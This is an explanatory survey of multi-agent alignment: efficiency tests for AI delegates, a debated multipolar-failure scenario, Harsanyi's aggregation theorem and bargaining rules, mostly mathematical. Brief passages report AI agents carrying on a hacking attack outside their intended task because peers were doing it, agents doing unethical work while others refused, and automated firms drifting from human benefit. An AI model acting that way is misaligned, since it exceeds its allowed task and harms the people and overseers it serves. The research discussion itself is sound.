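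In the prisoner's dilemma with perfectly faithful and rational agents, the first term is zero and so is w₀ − wₑ. If the agents cannot cooperate at all, the bound is 3 − 1 = 2. The actual loss from mutual defection is also 2, so the bound is exact here, and all of it comes from the agents' inability to cooperate.

The remainder R covers calibration, which is whether the agents weigh the parties against each other as the principals' total does. For example, if agent 2's utilities are ten times as large as its principal's, faithful agents that maximise their own total will let player 2 exploit player 1. This outcome is efficient, but it gives the principals a total of 5 instead of 6. Someone who asks only for efficiency, and not for the highest total, can therefore ignore calibration.

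Similar preferences among the agents don't guarantee a good result either. In the traveller's dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower claim, then adds a small bonus for whoever claimed less and deducts a small penalty from the other. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. Sourbut and colleagues show that in a version of the game, as the number of possible claims grows, the players' preferences become almost identical while the loss approaches the whole range of possible welfare. In other games, small individual mistakes can take the players from everyone's best result to nearly everyone's worst.

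In the paper's main simulation, the researchers varied one measure from 0 to 1 and held the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each and recorded the principals' average welfare. Welfare rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The pattern held in games with up to about a thousand outcomes, although the bounds became looser. The simulations check the formulas on random payoffs, but the practical case for the test depends on how often real AI systems face games like the prisoner's dilemma, which the simulations don't show.

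### The argument about multipolar failure

Alignment researchers often debate a scenario that extends the argument to a whole economy. Companies hand their management to AI systems that negotiate and act faster than people can. At first, each board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so one board after another gives them up, though each wishes the others would stop doing so. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and less of what they make benefits people, until they use up resources that people need to survive. Defenders of the scenario call this a failure of bargaining because every board approved each step, given what its competitors were doing, even though none wanted the result.

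Critics reply that the scenario describes ordinary misalignment, since the AI keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants. A faithful chief executive would tell the board where things were heading. It might have to invest heavily to stay competitive, but it would still use the proceeds for the shareholders. Faithful advisers would also warn governments, and a handful of powerful governments have the means and the motive to stop a catastrophe that would kill their leaders. On this view, solving alignment between one AI and one principal removes most of the danger, and the aligned systems can help design whatever cooperation is still missing.

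Defenders answer that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls add up. A system that is faithful in 99.99% of its decisions will still fail its principal about a hundred times in a million. Defenders also describe a military scenario in which loyal AI advisers sincerely recommend automatic threats as a deterrent. Leaders trust the advice because the systems have done well in other fields, and a war starts too quickly for anyone to intervene. The advisers' flaw is that they bargain badly. Critics doubt that leaders would delegate so much to systems that could not forecast such a war.

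Both sides accept that a faithful system may still bargain badly, but they disagree about how often it would be stuck in a bad joint outcome. A warning helps only if its recipient can act on it, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma who knows that mutual defection is coming still does best by defecting. A treaty or a regulator can change the payoffs, and honest advisers would make a treaty easier to negotiate. The scenario therefore gives a good reason to examine joint outcomes, but its most alarming step, in which companies stop benefiting their own shareholders, is hard to explain without individual misalignment as well.

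### Measuring alignment between players

Researchers have also tried to measure how closely the players in a game are aligned with one another. The extremes are usually common-payoff games, where every outcome gives all players the same utility, and constant-sum games, where whatever one player gains, others lose.

An obvious measure is the correlation between two players' payoffs across all outcomes. Another approach imagines a perfect world, in which everybody gets their favourite outcome at once, and divides the shortfall from it into two parts. The loss from conflict is the gap between the total payoff in that world and the highest achievable total. The loss from poor coordination is the gap between the highest achievable total and the actual one. The table gives both losses as shares of the range from everyone's worst result to everyone's best.

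| Game and outcome | Correlation of payoffs | Lost to conflict | Lost to poor coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling: both propose Thursday | 1 | 0% | 75% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: both defect | −0.69 | 40% | 40% |
| Matching pennies: any outcome | −1 | 50% | 0% |

In the scheduling game, two AI assistants each propose a day for a meeting. Agreeing on Tuesday is worth 4 to each principal, agreeing on Thursday is worth 1, and naming different days is worth 0. If each assistant expects the other to say Thursday, neither gains by saying Tuesday, so they settle on an inefficient outcome even though their interests are identical. In matching pennies, the players' interests are completely opposed, but every outcome is efficient because one player always wins the 1 that the other loses.

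Efficiency therefore doesn't measure how similar the parties' interests are. This is an advantage in a test of AI systems, because developers can't be expected to remove conflicts between the people their systems serve. A system fails the test only if it causes avoidable waste, so unavoidable conflict doesn't count against it. Unlike the percentages in the table, the result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's utility.

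A further proposal looks at behaviour as well as payoffs. It scores player B's alignment with player A as

(what A gets − the least B could have left A with) / (the most B could have given A − the least),

with A's own strategy held fixed. Individual capability in a delegation game has the same form, except that it uses the player's own utility. At mutual defection, B scores 0 towards A, since B could have raised A's payoff from 1 to 5 by cooperating. If we apply the same formula to an AI agent and the principal it serves, a defecting agent scores 1. The same act is perfectly aligned with one principal and perfectly misaligned with the other, so a claim that an agent is aligned is incomplete until one says with whom.

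Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, apply Pareto efficiency to stated values rather than payoffs. They score each change in the world's state between −1 and 1 according to how well it serves a value, and average the scores over many possible histories. An alignment equilibrium is a set of strategies where no agent can raise its own average by changing only its own strategy. A Pareto optimal alignment is one where no agent's average can rise without another's falling.

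Montes and Sierra's test case is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 6 each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection, and 9 and 0 when one player exploits the other. The simplest strategies cooperate with a fixed probability in every round. For the value of personal gain, the scores are rescaled payoffs, so mutual defection is still the equilibrium and still isn't Pareto optimal. For equality, Montes and Sierra report that any two equal probabilities form an equilibrium. Only two of these equilibria, both players always cooperating and both always defecting, rule out unequal rounds, so only these two are Pareto optimal. Permanent mutual defection is therefore Pareto optimal for equality but not for personal gain. The definition can't determine which values count, but it is useful once people have decided that.

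### Which party failed?

Principals who see an inefficient result can infer that a better one was feasible, but not that any particular agent is misaligned. A natural next step is to check whether each agent could have got more for its own principal with the others' behaviour held fixed.

In the example with the two passengers, car 1 could have doubled its passenger's utility from 2 to 4 on its own by taking the beach road, so it failed through either its preferences or its skill. At mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, neither agent could have done better by acting alone. The fault lies in the situation, which can be fixed by enabling the agents to make binding commitments or by changing the payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues remark that defecting is the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma, and that agents with better means of cooperating would not be facing one.

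In experiments by Shen and colleagues on AI consultancies, some agents refused to work on unethical proposals. The others stopped emailing them and finished the work, so a refusing agent could not change the result by itself. This suggests that good conduct by some members is not enough to keep the group from acting unethically. The experiments don't test whether a group made up entirely of aligned agents goes wrong, because some members did the unethical work, and all the agents shared one business goal instead of serving rival principals.

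Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a contrasting case, a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their intended task but carried on, and one gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Each of those agents could have stopped, so its peers' behaviour does not excuse its own.

Negotiation experiments supply the most direct evidence about efficiency. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of AI agents reached agreement 96.2% of the time, and their conversations read like competent bargaining. Only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto-efficient, and the average deal wasted 20.5% of the available joint value. The average loss is more informative than the share of efficient deals, because a deal that falls slightly short of the Pareto frontier also counts as inefficient. On one issue both sides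 wanted the same outcome, but 76.6% of deals did not include it. Either agent could have proposed it without giving anything up, which suggests poor skill rather than disloyalty or a situation like the prisoner's dilemma.

*From Chats to Markets* (2026) found a similar gap for buyers and sellers across 160 tasks. The best model, a version of Claude, came within a small margin of the Pareto frontier in 21.2% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. Each model reached deals that were both efficient and reasonably even in just over 8% of tasks. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4, so these rates may be out of date, but the distinction between an agreement and an efficient agreement still applies. Reading the transcripts alone would not have revealed it.

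Some bad deals reveal an individual failure. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), AI agents negotiated contracts in settings with and without chance events. They agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of the deals left an agent worse off than no deal. An agent can always refuse such a contract. The contracts were fairly efficient in settings without chance events but often not in settings with many, partly because the agents failed to write terms that depended on which events occurred.

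Chance also makes it harder to infer alignment from results. Großmann argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment, since an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. He compares this with negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time. The efficiency test should therefore compare the expected results of the available strategies, using principals' preferences that were fixed before the outcome was known.

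An outcome can also be efficient when an agent betrays its principal. If agent 1 defects in the prisoner's dilemma and agent 2 cooperates, the outcome is efficient, but agent 2 gets its principal 0 when it could have got 1 by defecting. Anyone who uses efficiency to judge a group of agents therefore still has to check whether each agent serves its own principal.

Estimating both how capable agents are and how well their preferences match requires data on the agents acting separately as well as together. Sourbut and colleagues, whose estimates assume such data, point out that observing agents only as a group doesn't show how well each would do alone, and that agents of fixed ability may never produce the better or worse outcomes needed for comparison. Even with such data, in 100 random games of various sizes, they found it far easier to estimate how well preferences matched than how capable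 the agents were.

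## The case for treating a group as one agent with a weighted sum of utilities

Pareto efficiency rules out some outcomes and leaves the rest unranked. Some economists and alignment researchers think that a group, or an AI acting for one, should rank all outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with the same weights in every decision. Their main support is a theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). If the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group respects its members' unanimous judgements, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

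### Harsanyi's theorem

Take a list of possible outcomes and all the lotteries over them. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each member i ranks the lotteries by the expected value of a utility function uᵢ.
2. The group ranks the same lotteries, using the same probabilities, by the expected value of a utility function U.
3. The group's ranking satisfies a Pareto condition.

There are then fixed weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every outcome x,

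U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

The constant does not affect the group's choices. The signs the weights can have depend on which version of the Pareto condition is used. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato follows the economist John Weymark in distinguishing three versions.

| Condition | What it requires for any lotteries p and q | Weights |
|---|---|---|
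| Pareto indifference | If every member is indifferent between p and q, so is the group | any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | If every member finds p at least as good as q, so does the group | zero or more |
| Strong Pareto | The same, and if some member also prefers p, the group prefers p | all positive |

The second premise is demanding. The theorem generally fails when members disagree about probabilities, and *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* objects that in many real situations nobody has any idea what the probabilities are.

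### A proof with four outcomes

The prisoner's dilemma has just enough outcomes to show why the theorem holds. The two players get (3, 3) if both cooperate, (5, 0) if only player 1 defects, (0, 5) if only player 2 defects, and (1, 1) if both defect. Suppose they form a group with utility function U.

1. Compare two lotteries. One gives a 75% chance of mutual cooperation and a 25% chance of mutual defection. The other is a coin toss over which player exploits the other. Both lotteries give each player an expected 2.5, so both players are indifferent between them.
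2. By Pareto indifference, the group is indifferent too, which means that ¾U(3, 3) + ¼U(1, 1) = ½U(5, 0) + ½U(0, 5).
3. Choose a₁, a₂ and b so that the formula a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b agrees with U at (3, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5). Three numbers are enough to match three values here, because the three points do not lie on one straight line.
4. The formula also obeys the equation in step 2, because it depends only on the players' expected utilities, and those are the same in both lotteries. It agrees with U on three of the four values in the equation, so it must agree on the fourth.

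*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a proof for any finite list of outcomes. Suppose the group's utility U is not a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant. Subtract from U the closest function of that form. The remainder adds up to zero across the outcomes and is perpendicular to every member's utilities. Start from the lottery that gives every outcome the same chance, and change each outcome's chance by a small positive multiple of the remainder there. No member's expected utility changes, but the group's rises. The group therefore prefers the new lottery even though every member is indifferent between the two, which contradicts Pareto indifference. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only shifts of this kind are between the two lotteries in step 1.

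The assumptions so far allow negative weights. A group that ranks lotteries by −(u₁ + u₂) is indifferent whenever both players are, so it satisfies Pareto indifference, but its favourite outcome is mutual defection.

We can rule this out by comparing mutual defection with a lottery that gives an 80% chance of (5, 0) and a 20% chance of (0, 5). The lottery is worth 4 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, so player 1 prefers it and player 2 is indifferent. The group's utility for the lottery minus its utility for mutual defection is 3a₁. Semistrong Pareto requires this difference to be at least zero, so a₁ cannot be negative. Strong Pareto requires it to be positive, so a₁ must be positive. Swapping the players gives the same result for a₂.

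This last argument needs a pair of lotteries for each member that matters only to that member. Such pairs also make the weights unique, apart from multiplying them all by the same positive number. Hänni proves the nonnegative case without such pairs, by separating two convex sets with a plane. Harsanyi's own proof relied on an unstated assumption, roughly that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Michael Resnik pointed this out in 1983 and that Harsanyi stated the assumption only in 1992. Later proofs don't need the assumption. It fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where no outcome gives both players 5, but the theorem still holds there.

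### A ranking is more than a choice

Every efficient point of a convex feasible set maximises some weighted sum of utilities, but the weights can differ from point to point. Harsanyi starts from a complete ranking of lotteries and derives a single set of weights that applies to every feasible set.

A group might value each outcome of the prisoner's dilemma at the lower of the two payoffs, which gives 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 when one player exploits the other. If every outcome is available, the group picks mutual cooperation, which is efficient and maximises the sum at equal weights. But it also ranks mutual defection above a coin toss over who exploits whom, although each player expects 2.5 from the toss and only 1 from mutual defection. If mutual cooperation became unavailable, the group would choose mutual defection even though both players would prefer the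 toss.

### An AI acting for humanity

In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen bases an argument about AI on the possibility of such a choice. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Mennen assumes that every person and the AI maximise expected utility, that the AI prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and that everyone shares at least one strict preference, say for C over D.

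These assumptions imply Pareto indifference. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B. Since everyone prefers C to D, they also prefer A mixed with a tiny chance of C to B mixed with the same chance of D. The AI must share that preference, however small the chance. The AI therefore cannot prefer B to A, since a small enough chance of C or D would not outweigh that preference. The same reasoning with A and B swapped shows that the AI cannot prefer A to B either. Any AI whose utility function is not a weighted sum of people's utilities would therefore, in some possible situation, choose what everyone thinks is worse.

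Readers of the essay asked how likely such a situation is, and why avoiding it should outweigh every other consideration. Mennen replies that adding a rule to choose whatever is best for everyone, whenever such an option exists, would improve the AI, but the AI would no longer maximise expected utility. This shows that an expected-utility maximiser with goals other than a weighted sum of utilities is a poor design, but not that an AI with the added rule is worse than a weighted-sum maximiser. Someone who cares less about maximising expected utility could keep the rule.

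Another reader pointed out that the argument assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. Mennen agreed and added the assumption, noting that if the population could change, people and possibly the AI itself would have an incentive to create, destroy or modify others to shift the total.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses Harsanyi's theorem to decide how to help people. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Karnofsky, 2022) argues that an ethics based on what other people need and want leads to a weighted sum of their utilities. Benefits then add up without limit. If a bednet is worth a certain amount for one person, a million bednets for a million similar people with the same weight are worth exactly a million times as much. Karnofsky calls such a population a "utility legion", because its interests can outweigh everything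 else. The philosopher Nebel replied that Harsanyi's premises alone don't prove that utility legions must be possible, and that the proof needs further assumptions, such as that utilities have no upper bound.

Karnofsky also shows that, under the Pareto condition, a promise can matter only through its effect on utilities. Suppose person A has made a promise to person B. Breaking it gives A 50 and B 10, while keeping it gives A 10 and B 20. In a separate case with no promise, either A or B will get an object. If A gets it, A has 49.9 and B has 10. If B gets it, A has 10.1 and B has 20. Anyone who would give the object to A must also approve of breaking the promise, because breaking it is slightly better for A than getting the object and the same for B, while keeping it is slightly worse for A than letting B have the object and the same for B.

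Karnofsky finds this uncomfortable because he is more confident that breaking promises is wrong than that it always has bad consequences. The essay therefore recommends the weighted sum for decisions such as where to donate, and allows other principles in the rest of life. An AI working for many people would face both kinds of decision, so the theorem may suit some of its tasks better than others.

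### Equality and the members' own attitudes to risk

*Total utilitarianism is fine* uses the theorem to argue against having a group care about equality as well as total utility. The members' utilities already reflect their aversion to risk, so a group that ranks outcomes by the lower payoff adds extra caution and turns down gambles that every member would accept. The essay concludes that a group may prefer equality between Alice and Bob only to the extent that Alice and Bob prefer certainty for themselves. Mennen similarly argues that adding a term for equality to an AI's utility function risks a choice that humanity unanimously rejects.

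The argument identifies a real drawback, but people may reasonably accept it. Both players prefer the coin toss to mutual defection only before they know the result, and whoever loses would rather have had the 1 from mutual defection. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics therefore accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes and reject it for gambles. A group can then maximise, for example, the expected value of total utility minus a tenth of the gap between the players. When its members unanimously prefer one certain outcome to another, the group will too, but it won't always share their unanimous preferences between gambles.

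The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* objects to the use of gambles in a different way. Suppose the value of a holiday depends only on its distance and duration. A travel agency also sells lotteries over holidays, and we define a lottery's distance and duration as the averages for the trips it might lead to. If the value of a lottery depends only on these two averages, and is also the average value of the trips, then value must rise linearly with distance and duration. This means the thousandth kilometre must matter as much as the first, although nobody meant to assume that.

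People differ from holidays here because someone who maximises expected utility judges a lottery by its average utility, while nobody shopping for a holiday cares about average distance. The group has to judge the lottery that way too only if the Pareto condition covers gambles. The post's objection is therefore strongest for those who, like the egalitarian critics, accept the condition only for outcomes that involve no risk.

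### When a group overrides its members slightly

No real group respects unanimity perfectly, but Nascimento (2026) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that Harsanyi's conclusion still holds approximately when the departures are small. Suppose that whenever every member finds x at least as good as y, the group's utility for x falls short of its utility for y by at most ε. Then some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with nonnegative weights and a constant added, is within ε/2 of the group's utility everywhere. Conversely, if such a sum is that close, the shortfall is never more than ε. With a finite list of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, the distance from the group's utility to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest shortfall.

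For example, the group that subtracts a tenth of the gap between the players has its largest violation between the two lotteries in step 1 of the proof. The players are indifferent between them, but the group values the mixture of mutual cooperation and mutual defection at 5 and the coin toss at 4.5. So ε is 0.5, and some weighted sum should stay within 0.25 of the group's utility. The plain sum minus 0.25 does.

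| Outcome | Group's utility | Nearest weighted sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5.75 | +0.25 |
| Only one player defects | 4.5 | 4.75 | −0.25 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1.75 | +0.25 |

The group must agree with this sum about any two options whose sums differ by more than 0.5. It may disagree about closer ones.

For the group that looks only at the lower payoff, the same comparison gives 2.5 against 0, so its ε is 2.5. Its utilities range only from 0 to 3, and even the nearest weighted sum is off by 1.25. The theorem still holds, but we learn little from it about how this group behaves. Nascimento points out that the result has content only if ε is smaller than the whole range of the group's utility, and that ε depends on the group's units, so doubling U doubles ε. Guaranteeing that all the weights in the approximation are positive requires a stronger condition than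 the obvious approximate version of strong Pareto.

Mennen grants that an AI's own weak preference could be harmless where people are indifferent, but warns that a strong one could override them. Nascimento's bound also makes this concession more precise by measuring how strong the preference is. The bound still assumes that the AI maximises expected utility, so it does not cover a system whose choices are inconsistent.

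### The theorem does not choose the weights

Every weighted sum with positive weights satisfies strong Pareto, even one that counts one member a thousand times as much as another. People who accept all of Harsanyi's premises can therefore still disagree about every case where the members' interests conflict.

Because weights and units are interchangeable, the weights mean nothing until someone fixes the members' utility scales, and sometimes they remain ambiguous even then. Suppose a third member's utility is always the sum of the first two members' utilities. If the group adds up all three, its utility function is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, which is the same as 3u₁ + 3u₂ − u₃. The third member's weight is positive in the first formula and negative in the second, although the group's choices are identical. This example is adapted from *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and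 Mongin, 2015).

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Everyone's utility must then be measured on the same scale. But the principle makes sense only if we can already compare different people's levels of well-being, and Harsanyi's premises give no way to do this. Karnofsky settles for weights that seem fair and expects most practical conclusions to survive any reasonable choice. That may be true when millions of people stand to gain from a donation. It is less plausible when an AI divides something between two rival principals, because the weights then determine how much each one gets. Bargaining rules and methods for standardising utility scales are attempts to provide a basis for choosing the weights.

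### Do the utilities measure well-being?

Harsanyi thought the theorem justified utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should maximise total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that it "does not yield utilitarianism as such". The utilities in the theorem describe choices between gambles and need not measure how well anyone's life goes.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the difference with people whose utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have the same total well-being as two people with 10 and 0, but their total utility is about 4.47, compared with 3.16 for the unequal pair. A group that maximises total utility would therefore favour the equal distribution, while a utilitarian would be indifferent.

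Weymark added that even summing utilities is a convention. If no member's utilities are negative, we could square them, and the new numbers would rank outcomes that are certain in the same order. The group's utility would then be a weighted sum of the square roots of these numbers, but the group would make the same choices.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer both objections by starting with an observer who is already a utilitarian. The observer ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, which is measured without reference to risk. Each person's well-being and utility rank these outcomes in the same order, but no other relation between them is assumed. Fleurbaey and Mongin then suppose that the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries while maximising expected utility and respecting Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer must also maximise a weighted sum of utilities. If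 the range of outcomes is rich enough, the two sums can rank riskless outcomes in the same order only if each person's well-being equals their utility up to a choice of zero and unit. Any other group that meets Harsanyi's conditions must then also maximise a weighted sum of well-being.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption about lotteries. In the square-root example, a utilitarian observer is indifferent between (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10). If the observer also maximises expected utility, they must be indifferent between (5, 5) and a coin toss between the other two. Yet both people prefer (5, 5), which gives each a utility of about 2.24, to the toss, which gives each an expected utility of about 1.58. The observer therefore cannot both add up well-being and respect the members' preferences about gambles. Sen's supporters can still distinguish well-being from utility, but they have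 to give up one of Harsanyi's conditions. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree that rejecting the conditions is the serious way to resist their conclusion.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves doubts that there is much to dispute. On this account, "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity before decision theory existed. People could say which of two lives was better, but the word was equally compatible with several ways of measuring how much better, and Harsanyi picked one of them. Greaves calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup" but accepts that the theorem supports only a weighted version of utilitarianism.

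The dispute matters if we want an AI to maximise human welfare. It matters less if we ask only whether a group can choose as a single agent would, because that question is about preferences, and the theorem answers it whatever the utilities measure. Hänni raises a different doubt, that some wholes may have preferences they do not hold on behalf of any part, as a human mind might if we divided it into subagents. Pareto indifference rules out such preferences in a group.

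### Fair lotteries

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, argued against the premise that a group should maximise expected utility. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and each has utility 1 with it and 0 without it. If both patients have a weight of 1, giving it to patient 1, giving it to patient 2 and tossing a coin all have an expected sum of 1, so a group that maximises expected utility must be indifferent between them. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives both patients a fair chance. That preference violates the independence axiom, which implies that a lottery between two equally good options is exactly as good as either. If the weights were 51 for patient 1 and 49 for patient 2, the group would have to reject the toss and give the kidney to patient 1.

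Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces this line of criticism from Diamond to Sen's 1970 work and a 1975 response by Harsanyi, who asks in its title whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality".

A commenter on Mennen's essay applied the problem to AI with an example in which one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither agent worse off in expectation than fighting would has to choose a lottery, such as a fair coin toss, over either certain result. But no expected-utility maximiser strictly prefers a lottery to all of its possible outcomes. Another commenter suggested that the two agents toss the coin first and then build an AI with the winner's goal. The AI would maximise expected utility, and both agents would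 expect to do better than by fighting. The first commenter replied that such an AI would not embody the agents' joint preferences, because the coin toss would have determined its goal. The arrangement may be enough in practice, provided the loser cannot back out after the toss.

Defenders of expected utility can also describe the outcomes in more detail. "Patient 1 gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "patient 1 gets the kidney by decree" would then be different outcomes, and a group could prefer the first without violating independence. If the patients care about fair treatment, their utilities will reflect it and Harsanyi's theorem applies as before. If they care only about who gets the kidney, the group prefers one of two outcomes that all its members consider equally good, which violates Pareto indifference. A group that values fair procedures more than its members do therefore has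 to give up either expected utility or unanimity.

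## The case for bargaining rules and geometric averages instead of sums

Harsanyi's theorem shows that a group meeting his conditions must maximise some weighted sum, but it does not determine the weights. Supporters of bargaining rules instead start by requiring Pareto efficiency, use a rule about fair gains to choose one efficient outcome, and treat the weights as a description of the result. An equal-weight sum can rank every division equally, as in the cake example with linear utilities. Demski's *Comparing Utilities* argues that a bargaining rule gives more guidance, because under it, two people splitting a dollar take 50 cents each.

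### Two rules and their axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, describes a negotiation by its feasible set and its disagreement point, the utilities (d₁, d₂) that the parties get if they fail to agree. The feasible set is closed, bounded and convex, and it contains something better for both parties than disagreement. The Nash bargaining solution, which is a different idea from Nash equilibrium, is the outcome with the highest product of gains,

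(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

among those that leave neither party below the disagreement point. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the agreement is Pareto-efficient.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of someone's utility does not change the agreement.
- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the agreed one remains, the agreement stands.

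The proof runs as follows.

1. Choose units so that disagreement is (0, 0) and the point with the highest product is (1, 1).
2. No feasible point then has u₁ + u₂ above 2. If one did, a small step from (1, 1) towards it would raise the product above 1.
3. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set whose frontier lies on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. On the larger set, efficiency and symmetry require (1, 1).
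4. The smaller set also contains (1, 1), so by contraction independence the answer there is the same.

Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that Nash's efficiency axiom can be replaced by the requirement that both parties gain from agreeing. Suppose disagreement is (0, 0), the parties can always throw utility away, and a rule picks (2, 2) when (2, 4) is feasible. If all of party 2's utilities are halved, the new feasible set lies inside the old one and still contains (2, 2), so contraction independence requires (2, 2) again. But scale invariance requires (2, 1). This contradiction rules out inefficient choices, so efficiency follows from the other requirements, although one of them, contraction independence, is the most disputed of Nash's axioms.

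Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, reach a different solution by replacing one of Nash's axioms. As Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, they keep the first three and replace contraction independence with individual monotonicity. This axiom requires that a party not end up worse off when the feasible set grows but the other party's best possible result stays the same. For two parties, the only rule that satisfies these axioms gives each the same fraction of its largest possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible.

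Nash's rule violates monotonicity. Suppose disagreement is (0, 0) and the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0). Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both select (0.75, 0.75). If (1, 0.7) then becomes feasible, Nash's rule selects it, and party 2 drops from 0.75 to 0.7 because the parties' options improved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises both parties to about 0.77.

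### A tariff negotiation

Kıbrıs compares the rules using a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate for membership. They have to agree on a tariff t between 0 and 1 that the candidate will charge on imports from the EU. The EU's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is √t, so the candidate is more risk-averse. If the talks fail, both get a utility of 0.

| Rule | What it requires | Tariff | EU's utility | Candidate's utility |
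|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | highest (1 − t) + √t | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Nash | highest (1 − t)√t | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1 − t = √t | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

All three outcomes are efficient. If we double the EU's utility function, which leaves its preferences unchanged, both bargaining rules still recommend the same tariff, but the tariff that maximises the sum falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma. With mutual defection as the disagreement point, both bargaining rules choose mutual cooperation, even if we multiply player 2's payoffs by ten.

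The bargaining rules do respond to attitudes to risk. If the candidate's utility were t instead of √t, both rules would set the tariff at 0.5, so the candidate loses by being cautious. This gives parties a reason to hide their caution. Kıbrıs reports that when both sides' rankings of the riskless outcomes are known, each side does best under Nash's rule by claiming to be as willing to take risks as those rankings allow, whatever the other claims. An AI system that asked users for their preferences and maximised the product of their gains would therefore reward them for pretending to be more willing to take risks than they are.

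Nash meant his solution as a prediction as well as a recommendation. The prediction has theoretical support, because when two people take turns proposing how to divide something, the equilibrium division approaches Nash's solution as they become more patient.

### Garrabrant's argument

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, defends Nash bargaining by imagining someone who must choose for a group without knowing which member they will be. A utilitarian in this position maximises average expected utility over the people they might be, while an egalitarian maximises the expected utility of whoever does worst. Philosophers often use "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" differently, and Garrabrant agreed with readers that the argument concerns preference satisfaction rather than welfare.

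The utilitarian and the egalitarian both need a scale for each person's utility, and a bad choice of scale lets one person dominate. If Cookie Monster gets a huge number of units of utility from each cookie, the utilitarian gives him nearly everything. If Oscar the Grouch can never get more than a tiny fraction of a unit, the egalitarian spends nearly everything on raising that fraction. The utilitarian also needs a probability of being each person, and the egalitarian needs a zero point for each person's utility. Garrabrant thinks we have some idea how to set the probabilities and zeros, but little idea how to set the scales.

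He solves this by choosing utility scales on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree. He first finds the option that maximises the average logarithm of utility, which is the same as maximising the product when everyone has the same probability. Rescaling someone's utility only adds a constant to its logarithm, so the choice of scales doesn't change which option is best. He then rescales so that everyone gets 1 at that option. By the argument in step 2 of Nash's proof, no option then has an average utility above 1, so the utilitarian approves. The egalitarian also approves, because nobody can get more than 1 without someone else getting less than 1.

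In the tariff example, the scales are 1.5 for the EU and about 1.73 for the candidate. At a tariff of one third, each side gets a scaled utility of 1. Their total of 2 is the highest possible, and any other tariff leaves one side below 1. Garrabrant shows that if everyone must end up with the same utility, the scales and the resulting utilities are unique.

The argument defends the outcome well, but it does not establish how much one person's utility is worth compared with another's. The scales depend on the available options, so a new option that moves the Nash solution changes them even if nobody's preferences have changed. A utilitarian who already had a way of comparing people's utilities would have no reason to adopt these scales, although Garrabrant suggests that such a person might still choose Nash bargaining for the sake of fairness.

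### Converting geometric weights into linear ones

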